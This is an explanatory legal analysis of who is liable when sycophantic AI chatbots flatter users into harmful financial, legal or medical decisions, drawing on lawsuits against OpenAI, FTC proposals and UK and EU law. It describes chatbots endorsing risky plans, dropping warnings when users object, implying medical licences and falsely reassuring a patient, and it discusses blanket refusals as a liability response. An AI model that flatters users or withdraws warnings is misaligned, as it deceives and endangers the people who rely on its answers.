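
### Can flattery move a chatbot across the line?

In finance it can, at least as far as the content of an answer is concerned. ChatGPT might give the pension client any of these replies:

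| Reply | Is it flattering? | Is it advice on a particular investment? |
|---|---|---|
| "A single share can lose half its value in a year." | No | Probably not |
| "You clearly have good instincts about companies." | Yes | Probably not |
| "Putting 80% of your pension into this share makes sense for you." | Yes | Yes |
| "Don't buy it. You couldn't afford the loss." | No | Probably |

The third reply endorses the plan she proposed. That is still advice, because an adviser who approves a client's idea is advising on its merits. The reply also presents the purchase as suitable for her, so it would count as a personal recommendation if a regulated firm gave it. A chatbot that began with general information could give a reply like this within a few messages just by becoming more agreeable.

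The fourth reply shows why the advice rules are a poor way to target sycophancy. It is the answer she needs, but it is just as much an opinion on whether to buy the share. A developer would have to block both replies to stay safely outside the perimeter, but might still allow the compliment about her instincts.

None of these replies determines whether the developer is in the business of advising. One flattering answer wouldn't put it in that business, but millions might, especially if the developer had added tools for linking bank accounts or earned referral fees. Whether the developer is in that business may be the most important question for the perimeter review that Mills proposed.

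The UK rules on financial promotions fit flattery better. An unauthorised business may not communicate an invitation or inducement to invest unless an authorised firm has approved it or an exemption applies. The FCA looks for an element of persuasion, which an enthusiastic endorsement of the client's plan could have. A blunt warning against the plan could not be an inducement to buy. A court might still hesitate to find that a developer is promoting a share it has no interest in selling.

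Flattery alone will rarely bring a chatbot under medical device rules. If ChatGPT told the man that his lump was almost certainly nothing, he might rely on the answer as a diagnosis. But in the UK and the EU, the product's status would still depend on the purpose its maker had given it, which one bad answer doesn't change. US regulators can also consider a product's design, so evidence that a developer had deliberately trained a model to assess symptoms would count against the developer. Evidence that the model was too agreeable probably wouldn't, since a company can make its chatbot agreeable without intending any medical use.

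A chatbot can more easily break the laws against impersonation through flattery. A lonely user in California might write, "You're basically my therapist, aren't you?" A sycophantic chatbot could reply, "Yes, and I'm fully qualified to help you," because that is what the user wants to hear. The reply would imply a professional licence even if the developer had never advertised one. Developers can fairly easily deal with that lie by training the model to deny having a licence whenever the subject comes up. But the same model could still tell the man with the lump, truthfully, that it isn't a doctor and then tell him not to worry about the biopsy.

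## Who is liable when a person loses by following flattering advice?

Someone who loses by following flattering advice can usually sue a professional who passed it on, and often a firm whose AI gave it. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is much harder to sue, especially if the advice cost the person money but caused no injury.

In English law, contracts will settle many of these disputes and negligence most of the rest, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement. To win in negligence, a claimant has to prove that:

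1. the defendant owed them a duty of care;
2. the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution a court expects;
3. that failure caused the loss;
4. the loss was foreseeable.

Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), English courts have usually required a claimant who lost money through careless advice to show, as well as carelessness, that the speaker assumed responsibility for the advice and that the claimant reasonably relied on it. US courts recognize a similar claim, negligent misrepresentation.

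Suppose the builder with the weak claim believes the 70% estimate, turns down the $60,000 settlement, spends $40,000 on a trial and loses. He is $100,000 worse off than if he had settled.

### The professional

The builder's lawyer owes him a duty because she agreed to advise him and he had good reason to rely on her. Proving that she was careless is harder. He needs evidence that a competent lawyer who had read the contract and his email would have put his chance of winning much lower than 70%. Losing the trial doesn't show that her estimate was wrong, because claims with a 70% chance of winning fail three times in ten.

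A disclaimer won't protect a lawyer much. The American Bar Association's model rules don't let her limit liability for malpractice in advance unless the client has independent legal advice. She is also still responsible for an estimate she gives a client, even if she adds a note that "AI can make mistakes".

Barrister Magazine's *When AI Lies* describes a harder case, in which a client relies on an AI's wrong conclusion that a deal needs no approval, and no lawyer has reviewed it. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce suggests looking for the careless act that allowed the bad output, such as a decision about design, testing or deployment. By that approach, letting unreviewed advice reach a client could itself be negligent.

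### The firm that deploys the AI

The best-known case against a company that deployed a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about CA$650 in damages.

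Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss without having to prove that any employee had approved the chatbot's answer, though the error had nothing to do with flattery. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the Taskforce expects an English court to reach a similar result when a business presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority. A court may be less likely to treat a firm as the maker of a chatbot's answers if the firm clearly labels them as AI-generated and unreviewed.

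Regulated firms can rely less on such labels. If the 62-year-old pension client buys the share on her UK broker's advice, she can sue for losses caused by a breach of the suitability rules, and FCA rules stop the broker from excluding that liability. But if the AI only praises her instincts, her best argument may be that the broker breached the Consumer Duty, which gives customers no right to sue, though she could still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest creates no private right to sue either, so customers usually bring other claims in arbitration.

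According to A&O Shearman, if a hospital is liable for its AI under its non-delegable duty, even though it was not careless, it could seek a contribution from the developer. But the developer's contract may rule that out, and the hospital would then have to pay for a fault it did not create.

### The developer

Most chatbot users have a contract with the developer, but it promises them little. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a framework for evaluating AI agents, describes how consumer terms shift risk to users through warnings about professional advice, "as is" clauses and caps on liability. OpenAI's US terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, which is $240 for someone who paid $20 a month for a year.

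Courts don't always enforce these terms. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions must be fair.

Outside the contract, a developer may argue that it owed no duty because the use was unforeseeable, but this is hard to defend when the use is asking health questions. Hansen cites a survey in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* in which 52% of Americans had used AI to check symptoms. A third of those said they would skip or delay care if an AI told them it was unnecessary.

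Negligent misstatement is a weaker claim, because the Taskforce doubts that a developer "makes" the statements its chatbot gives users. Jasper Wong, however, argues in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* that a company that markets an "intelligent assistant" may have a duty to give users roughly the service of a human secretary. He relies on recent UK Supreme Court cases that tie an adviser's responsibility to the purpose of the advice. Even if he is right, few people expect a secretary to assess a lump or a pension, so the pension client would need stronger evidence of what the developer had promised.

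A developer can also take on a duty voluntarily. The Taskforce thinks this is more likely if the company has already released software updates to reduce a risk. Under a related rule, US courts can hold people liable for carelessly carrying out a promise or effort to protect others, but the rule generally covers only physical harm, so it wouldn't help the builder.

### When the user had already decided

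Sycophancy gives defendants an argument that they wouldn't have after an ordinary mistake. The AI told the user what they already wanted to hear, so the defendant can say that the user would have done the same thing without the advice. The pension client wanted the share before she asked about it, and the builder was always certain that the homeowner had agreed to pay.

To hold the lawyer liable, the builder has to show that he would probably have settled if she had honestly told him 30%. The comparison is less clear for the chatbot's developer, because a safer chatbot might have refused to discuss the claim or might have warned him about his email. He might have gone to trial anyway after a refusal, but he might have settled after a warning.

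Asking for advice is some evidence that a person was still undecided. A claimant also doesn't have to show that the advice was the only reason for their decision. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an investor who relied partly on a false statement and partly on his own mistake still won. That was a deceit case, but California's test for causation in negligence is also flexible, requiring only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

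Evidence about other people may not be enough to prove that flattery changed what a particular claimant did. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, 50% of people apologised after flattery and 75% after criticism. If criticism never puts anyone off apologising, about half of those who did not apologise after flattery would have done so after criticism, so there is an even chance that flattery made the difference for any one of them. Civil courts require more than an even chance, so a claimant with no other evidence would narrowly lose.

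Investigators can also rerun the conversation with the user's hopes removed. A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce expects simulations with different inputs or guardrails to help prove causation. If the chatbot warns a neutral user but reassures a hopeful one, the claimant has good evidence that sycophancy changed the answer. This doesn't show that the answer changed the claimant's decision. The test also needs the original model, which may be unavailable because developers retire models quickly.

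### Sharing the blame

Courts may reduce damages if the claimant was partly to blame. Suppose the builder had no lawyer and asked a general-purpose chatbot about his claim, but didn't mention his email and ignored a warning to get legal advice. If he could sue the developer at all, his $100,000 loss might be worth very different amounts in different places:

| Rule | Example | He is 60% to blame | He is 10% to blame |
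|---|---|---|---|
| Damages fall in proportion to his fault | California | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| He gets nothing if more than half at fault | Florida, in most negligence cases | Nothing | $90,000 |
| He generally gets nothing if at all at fault | North Carolina | Nothing | Nothing |

English courts also reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) cites the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. The builder who hides his email resembles that driver, but someone who gives the chatbot all the facts and believes its answer does not, particularly if the chatbot withdrew its warning when they objected.

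### When is a chatbot a defective product?

Strict product liability can avoid some of these difficulties because a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. A flattering chatbot would have a design defect, meaning a flaw in the product's design rather than a fault in one copy. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design causes harm and the maker can't show that its benefits outweigh its risks.

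Under the second test, a claimant would point to a safer design, such as a model that repeats a serious warning when the user objects. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows a developer can make a model less sycophantic, but OpenAI could reply that people value a supportive chatbot. That defense would be harder to make if the chatbot had reassured someone with signs of a blood clot.

For product liability law to apply, a court must first accept that a chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A US appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what its designers intended. In 2021, the EU's top court reached a similar result for a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours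 instead of minutes.

Even if a chatbot is a product, these rules mainly cover injury and damage to property:

| Loss | US strict product liability | UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man with a lump skips his biopsy and his cancer spreads | Possible, if the chatbot is a product | Unlikely, because the Act generally covers physical goods | Possible |
| The pension client loses £72,000 | Usually no | No | No |
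| The builder loses $100,000 | Usually no | No | No |

Product liability doesn't cover most losses from flattering financial or legal advice, however badly the AI is designed. The reason is mostly practical. One careless statement can cost an unlimited number of people money, and courts are wary of making its author liable to all of them. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether the Consumer Protection Act should cover software that isn't part of a physical product.

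The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software and AI systems, and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but an existing AI system can come under the new directive if it is substantially modified, including through a software update.

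The directive also makes some facts easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. That should help a patient who can't find out how a developer trained its model. It may help less with proving whether he had already decided to skip the biopsy, because that depends on his state of mind.

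The maker can't exclude this liability by contract. But according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a bad answer is more like the horseradish column than like faulty software. The patient would therefore do better to sue over the model's tendency to give in than over one false sentence. The EU has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, so each country's law still governs purely financial losses.

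### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, is suing OpenAI over health advice. The allegations below come from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco on 21 July, and no court has tested them.

Winters began asking ChatGPT about his symptoms in 2024, after doctors had largely dismissed them. At first it advised him to see a doctor, but it did so less often as the conversations grew longer. When he later described dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, it told him to rest in a recliner and treat the problem as serious only after eight to ten more episodes. It also used his faith to reassure him. On 13 July 2025, he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, hours after ChatGPT had told him that a tender groin was probably "not something dangerous". His doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused the clots.

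Winters's injury is physical, which makes his claim much stronger than the builder's would be. It is less clear how much of the advice was sycophantic. He was looking for someone to take his symptoms seriously, and ChatGPT may have given other people with the same symptoms the same wrong diagnosis. He could win without proving sycophancy, but he would need to identify another defect.

His lawyers make eight claims, including design defect, failure to warn and negligence. One is against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for allegedly taking over the safety work on GPT-4o and cutting it to a few days. Another relies partly on California's law against AI systems that imply they hold a medical licence, but that law took effect almost six months after his injury. An older ban on practising medicine without a licence was already in force when he was injured.

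How much Winters could recover may depend on which state's fault rules apply. His lawyers rely on California law, but he lives in Florida and his most recent church was in North Carolina. If a court found him 60% to blame, he could recover 40% of his loss under California's rule and probably nothing under Florida's or North Carolina's.

MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* quotes OpenAI's response that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. Winters's lawyers reply that more than 230 million people ask it health questions every week, a figure they attribute to OpenAI. They also want the court to order OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, which would prevent anyone from rerunning his or other claimants' conversations on the original model.

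*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, is the leading case on whether sycophancy is a design defect. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which his parents say validated his most harmful thoughts. They are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of the chatbot, that he broke the terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents respond that a product should not reinforce suicidal thoughts, whatever their origin.

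Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with similar cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review counts 12 and notes that the plaintiffs complain of a "sycophantic design". MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that four more people sued on 14 October and that their lawyers expect those cases to join the group.

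In *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, a family blames ChatGPT's dosing recommendations for a fatal overdose. In a federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that a sycophantic ChatGPT reinforced his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that the case will continue alongside the state cases. A claim for his mother's death avoids the argument about the user's own wishes, because she never asked ChatGPT for anything.

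None of these suits is about a bad investment or a lost settlement. Nippon Life's case against OpenAI is about money, but the plaintiff is the user's opponent.

### Speech and platform immunity

US developers have two further defences. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. It protects a forum when one user gives another bad medical advice, but it looks weak as a defence for a chatbot, which writes its own answers. A developer might argue that a sycophantic answer only repeats the user's belief, but ChatGPT added information of its own when it told Winters how many more dizzy spells to wait for.

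The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to liability. Courts are reluctant to punish people for publishing ideas, and users have an interest in receiving them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies later agreed to settle, so no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning.

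The distinction between design and content may favour claims about sycophancy. A developer can change a model to keep its warnings when users object, without having to ban any particular opinion. However, a jury can recognise the defect only by reading what the chatbot said, so design and content will be hard to separate at trial.

### Why a claim in the UK may fail

The UK has no equivalent of Section 230 for a chatbot's own answers, but claimants have other problems. In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO published an analysis of AI assistants under the law of England and Wales. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, describes its four scenarios:

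- A wellbeing assistant seems caring but misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse.
- A personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are not in the user's interest.
- A legal assistant linked to a legal centre gives wrong advice about housing or benefits claims.
- A companion gradually reinforces a user's political views, which become more intolerant.

In all four cases, the researchers struggled to find an effective way for the user to get redress. The companion case is the clearest example of sycophancy and probably also the hardest to sue over, because English law doesn't compensate people for becoming more intolerant.

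Smakman gives several reasons for this result. The UK has no AI-specific statute, and stronger rules apply only when an assistant meets certain thresholds, such as having a medical purpose. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an explanation of a particular answer. Courts have not settled what standard of care a developer must meet. Users also have to notice the problem themselves, and trusting the assistant too much may weaken their claim.

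Flattery makes that last problem worse. The pension client might blame the market for her loss and never think of complaining about the advice.

The Taskforce reached a more optimistic conclusion seven months later, partly because it considered whether English law has principles that could decide these claims, while the Ada Lovelace Institute and AWO considered whether an ordinary person could use those principles to get compensation. These are different questions, so both conclusions can be right. The Taskforce partly addresses the shortage of evidence by noting that courts can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records. But someone still has to start the case, and Wong doubts that many individuals would find it worthwhile to sue OpenAI over a careless statement.

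### Could liability make the advice worse?

Because developers may have to pay for harmful answers but will rarely have to pay for refusing to give helpful ones, their cheapest response to more liability may be a chatbot that refuses to discuss symptoms, investments or lawsuits. Winters's lawyers are asking for something close to this. They want fixed refusals of questions about diagnosis and treatment, and a pause on OpenAI's health products until independent auditors find them safe.

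Fixed refusals might have sent Winters to a doctor sooner. But they would also stop a chatbot from telling someone else that a swollen leg and shortness of breath can mean a blood clot and need urgent care. Suppose 1,000 people with those symptoms ask a chatbot what to do, and it tells 950 to get help and falsely reassures 50. Refusing to answer would spare the 50 false reassurance but deprive the other 950 of a correct warning. If more than 50 of those 950 stayed at home as a result, the refusals would leave more people without care than the bad answers did.

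Narrower liability would do less damage. A court could hold a developer responsible when its chatbot warns a user of a serious risk and then withdraws the warning only because the user objects. The developer could comply without stopping the chatbot from discussing the subject, so the 950 people would still get their answer.

Some developers may also hesitate to fix sycophancy if issuing safety updates helps to create a duty of care. A&O Shearman thinks the risk of doing nothing will probably outweigh this, because a company that knows about a danger and doesn't act may breach any duty it already owes and is more likely to face a claim.

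## Can consumer protection law deal with sycophancy where professional rules do not apply?

Consumer protection law applies to almost every company that sells to the public, including developers without a professional licence. A regulator usually only has to show that a practice was likely to mislead people, so it matters less whether a particular user had already made up her mind. But this law mostly governs what a developer says about its chatbot, so a developer that describes its chatbot honestly could comply even if the chatbot gives bad advice.

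Suppose a developer advertises its assistant as giving "objective answers, whatever you're hoping to hear". Before release, its staff ask the assistant the same questions about risky investments twice, changing only whether the user seems keen to invest. The assistant warns the user in 90% of the neutral conversations but only 55% of those with a keen user. The developer releases it anyway, and the 62-year-old pension client pays for a subscription.

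### Deception in US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Consumers can't sue under Section 5 themselves, though many states have similar laws that let them. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a US privacy group, summarises the test for deception that the FTC adopted in 1983:

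1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. A consumer acting reasonably would be misled.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's decisions about the product.

The developer in the example has a serious problem, because its own tests contradict its advertisement. Companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products, and a good motive is no defence. The FTC has already brought such cases against AI companies. It alleged that Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in independent testing, and that DoNotPay never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one. Even ACT, a trade group for app developers, supports enforcement against a company that knowingly markets something materially different from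 what it promised.

The hardest thing to prove is usually that the company made the claim. A developer might say that "objective" is puffery, a boast too vague for reasonable people to rely on. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, classes real slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery. If a claim is only implied and its meaning isn't reasonably clear, the FTC needs evidence of how consumers understood it, such as a survey. The second half of the example's slogan, "whatever you're hoping to hear", is more useful to the FTC than the first because it promises something specific.

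The FTC cites a figure that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on AI, but it doesn't show what they think developers train their systems to do. Consumers might expect a system that balances accuracy with a pleasant tone.

Sayyed also objects that "accuracy" means little for advice on a subject such as marriage, where many answers are defensible, and would limit the FTC to claims that someone can verify. Sycophancy is easier to verify than accuracy, because someone can check whether the assistant warned keen users less often than otherwise identical users without knowing the best answer to the pension client's question.

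Materiality should be easier to show, since the FTC presumes it for express claims and for claims about performance, health or safety. The developer could point out that people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering replies. But someone can enjoy hearing that she is right and still want to know that the assistant tells almost everyone they are right.

### Unfairness

The FTC can also act against an unfair practice, even if the company made no claims. As EPIC explains, the practice must be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm.

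The pension client could hardly have avoided the injury, because she received one answer and had no way of knowing what a neutral user would have been told. The developer would reply that she could have paid for professional advice, and that the assistant helps millions of people. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because the fair comparison is with a less sycophantic version of the same assistant, which would still provide most of that help.

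Injury is probably the hardest part of this test to prove. The developer's figures show that warnings disappeared, but not how many users then lost money. The FTC would need complaints, account records or a survey of users to connect the missing warnings with losses.

Not testing a system is legally risky for a developer. When the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly, it criticised the company for failing to test or monitor the system's accuracy.

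### The FTC's proposed statement

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader use of the deception test. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal assumes that AI companies have told consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems faithfully pursue users' objectives. A company may therefore be deceiving users if it steers answers towards objectives they did not request and would not reasonably expect. It can avoid liability by disclosing those objectives, but only if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

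The proposal's main target is state AI law. In December 2025 an executive order directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act, which it says may push developers to alter answers to avoid liability for discrimination. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) said it was concerned about the subversion of AI systems "for ideological ends".

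The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC to drop the proposal. In a comment filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), they argue that only Congress or the courts can override state law. But they agree that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models and that the companies may be legally accountable for those statements.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal with no effective date at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. Even if adopted, it would not be binding law. BCLP (2026), another law firm, says policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

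The proposal mentions neither sycophancy nor engagement. Eran Kahana presents the connection as his own inference in Stanford Law School's September post. He argues that an engagement target is an objective users did not ask for, so a developer that hides it could be deceiving them. He adds that the FTC would still have to meet the usual test for deception.

The inference is reasonable, partly because the FTC's theory covers undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", in the words of Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. The FTC's proposal also says that truth and accuracy are "in many cases implicit objectives" of a request, in a passage quoted by TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group. This offers a reply to a developer who argues that flattery doesn't steer users because it gives them exactly what they want. Someone who asks whether to put 80% of her pension into one share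 presumably wants an accurate answer, even if she hopes it is yes.

Consumer protection law is harder to apply to accidental sycophancy. The FTC distinguishes deliberate design choices from hallucinations, which it attributes to the limits of the technology. A model that learned to flatter because raters liked agreement falls between the two. But if the developer measured the problem and released the model anyway, the flattery looks much more like a choice. The attorneys general similarly think hallucinations may eventually become avoidable and so depend on developers' decisions.

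The First Amendment could also limit the FTC. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) compares the proposal to a federal agency ordering newspapers to print disclaimers about their accuracy. The three groups accept that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing claims, but not the substance of what their systems say. On that view, the FTC could pursue the developer in the example over its slogan, but would have much more trouble pursuing a developer that had promised nothing and trained its assistant to be agreeable.

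### The attorneys general's letter

In a letter dated 9 December 2025, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* also lists Microsoft, Apple and Replika as recipients.

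The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) explains that the letter treats such outputs as possible "dark patterns", meaning designs that trick or pressure users. The letter also relies on state laws that require companies to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. The attorneys general wanted companies to test models for sycophancy before release, allow independent audits, and tell users who had received harmful sycophantic answers. Companies had until 16 January 2026 to respond.

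Several of these demands resemble proposals that former federal officials had published a month earlier in Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025). The officials also proposed recalling chatbots whose dangerous sycophancy a company can't fix. They doubted that companies would adopt such measures voluntarily, because some could reduce revenue.

The letter imposed no new duty, and President Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws two days after the letter's date. Some officials have since acted separately. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails. The attorney general accuses the company of spurring young people to crime and violence, so the case will probably have little to do with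 investment or medical advice.

The FTC's power to demand documents may matter more, since probably only the developer has the test results that make the example so clear. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement and how they test for harm. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports further demands this October, but those concern safety incidents, not flattery.

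### Laws that describe flattery

A few legislators have tried to regulate the behaviour directly, mostly to protect children. California's AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritise validating a user's beliefs over factual accuracy or the child's safety. That is close to a legal definition of sycophancy, but the governor vetoed the bill in October 2025.

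Washington State's 2026 law on companion chatbots bans manipulative techniques with minors, including excessive praise meant to create emotional attachment or prolong use. California's SB 243, also now law, deals mainly with disclosure and the risk of suicide. As the journalist Jordan Mills notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026), it lets injured users sue without waiting for a regulator. Neither law would do much for a 62-year-old asking a chatbot about her pension.

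### Unfair commercial practices in the UK and EU

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive share an origin and apply similar tests. A trader can breach either through a misleading statement, a misleading omission, aggressive pressure or a lack of "professional diligence". The practice must also be likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as buying or keeping a product, that they would not otherwise have taken.

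The developer's slogan is probably a misleading statement about what the assistant does. The developer also doesn't mention the tests, which could be a misleading omission if people need that information to decide whether to subscribe.

The requirement of professional diligence is the most promising route against a developer that never claimed its assistant was objective. It means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field, acting in good faith, though it doesn't turn the trader into a professional adviser. Selling advice software without disclosing its known tendency to drop its warnings is hard to reconcile with that standard. The developer couldn't defend itself by showing that competitors' chatbots are just as flattering, because a common practice isn't necessarily honest.

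The transactional decision is likely to be the hardest element to establish. The pension client's subscription counts. Under European Commission guidance, a decision to continue using a service also counts, which helps when the chatbot is free. Her purchase of the share might count too. But a patient who cancels a free NHS biopsy hasn't decided to buy or keep anything, and neither has a builder who rejects a settlement. Although those decisions caused the harm, a regulator would have to base its case on why the patient and the builder used the chatbot.

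Enforcement could be quicker in the UK than in the United States. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that aren't commercial. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and if that choice causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, so harm from a cancelled biopsy could qualify. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

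The ban can apply even if the developer didn't intend the harm, because it covers a system that has the effect of distorting behaviour. The Commission recognises in its guidelines that a model can learn manipulative techniques from training on human feedback, which is roughly how sycophancy arises.

Even so, a regulator would struggle to show that an assistant that says "good idea" too often is using a manipulative technique rather than just giving poor advice. The case would be stronger if the developer had found that flattery made keen users ignore risks and had then trained the assistant to flatter them more. In the example, the developer only tolerated the behaviour, so the AI Act is probably a weaker basis for action than the rules on unfair commercial practices.

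### Honest about bad advice

Consumer law forbids deceiving people, but it doesn't generally require a company to advise them in their own interest. The difference becomes clear if the developer responds to a regulator by changing as little as possible:

| What the developer does | Consumer law | Suitability duty, if a regulated firm gave the same unsuitable advice |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the assistant objective and hides the tests | Probably broken | Broken |
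| Stops calling it objective but changes nothing else | A breach is harder to prove | Broken |
| Also warns users clearly that it tends to agree with them | Probably met, unless the practice is unfair or manipulative | Broken |
| Trains it to keep its warnings when users are keen | Probably met | Met, if the advice now fits the client |

The third row is the most troubling because a prominent warning could cure the deception while leaving the pension client with the same bad recommendation. A regulated adviser can't make an unsuitable recommendation suitable by disclosing that they tend to agree with clients.

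Consumer law does have an advantage in scale. A suitability complaint concerns whether one recommendation fitted one client, while a consumer regulator could start from the gap between 90% and 55% and act for every user at once, possibly before the pension client has bought the share.

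## Should AI developers owe their users a fiduciary's duties?

A fiduciary duty would apply to a developer that honestly warns users that its assistant tends to agree with them but changes nothing else, whereas consumer law may not. Several scholars have proposed such a duty, but no court or legislature in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to have imposed a general fiduciary duty on chatbot developers. A bill in the US Congress comes closest, but it covers AI agents that act for people and would not apply to most chatbot advice.

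Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes the most detailed case for the duty. Lange, a philosopher, uses fiduciary law to argue about how developers ought to run their companies, and doesn't claim that a user could win a lawsuit on this basis today.

### From design to duty

Lange's argument has four premises:

1. **Discretion.** Developers decide how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and they can change all of this after people have started using it. Their choices affect users' decisions, mental health, time and attention.
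2. **Vulnerability.** Users can't inspect the training or the tests, so they can't check whether the assistant is working in their interests. Changing the settings or leaving gives them little protection.
3. **Reliance.** Over weeks and months, users share information, personalise the assistant and come to depend on the developer's judgement in maintaining it.
4. **Undertaking.** The developer has, in effect, undertaken to act in users' interests.

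The fourth premise matters most and is the easiest to doubt. Employers also have discretion over people who depend on them, but they aren't their employees' fiduciaries. Lange adopts the theory that a person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, expressly or by implication, to act in someone else's interest, if the other person reasonably relies on that undertaking. Developers don't put such a promise in their contracts, but Lange finds it in the product's design, because an assistant built for advice or support seems attentive and concerned for the user, and so encourages the user to rely on it.

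The undertaking is stronger if the assistant is meant for sensitive matters, invites personal disclosures and is designed for long-term use. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets all three conditions once someone has used it for months, customised it and told it a lot about themselves. All the duties then apply, though the maker of a companion must do more to meet them than the maker of a productivity tool.

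Under this theory, the 62-year-old pension client would have a good case if she had discussed her retirement with a chatbot for a year, but a weak one if she had signed up that morning to ask about one share. A regulated adviser would owe her a suitable recommendation even at their first meeting.

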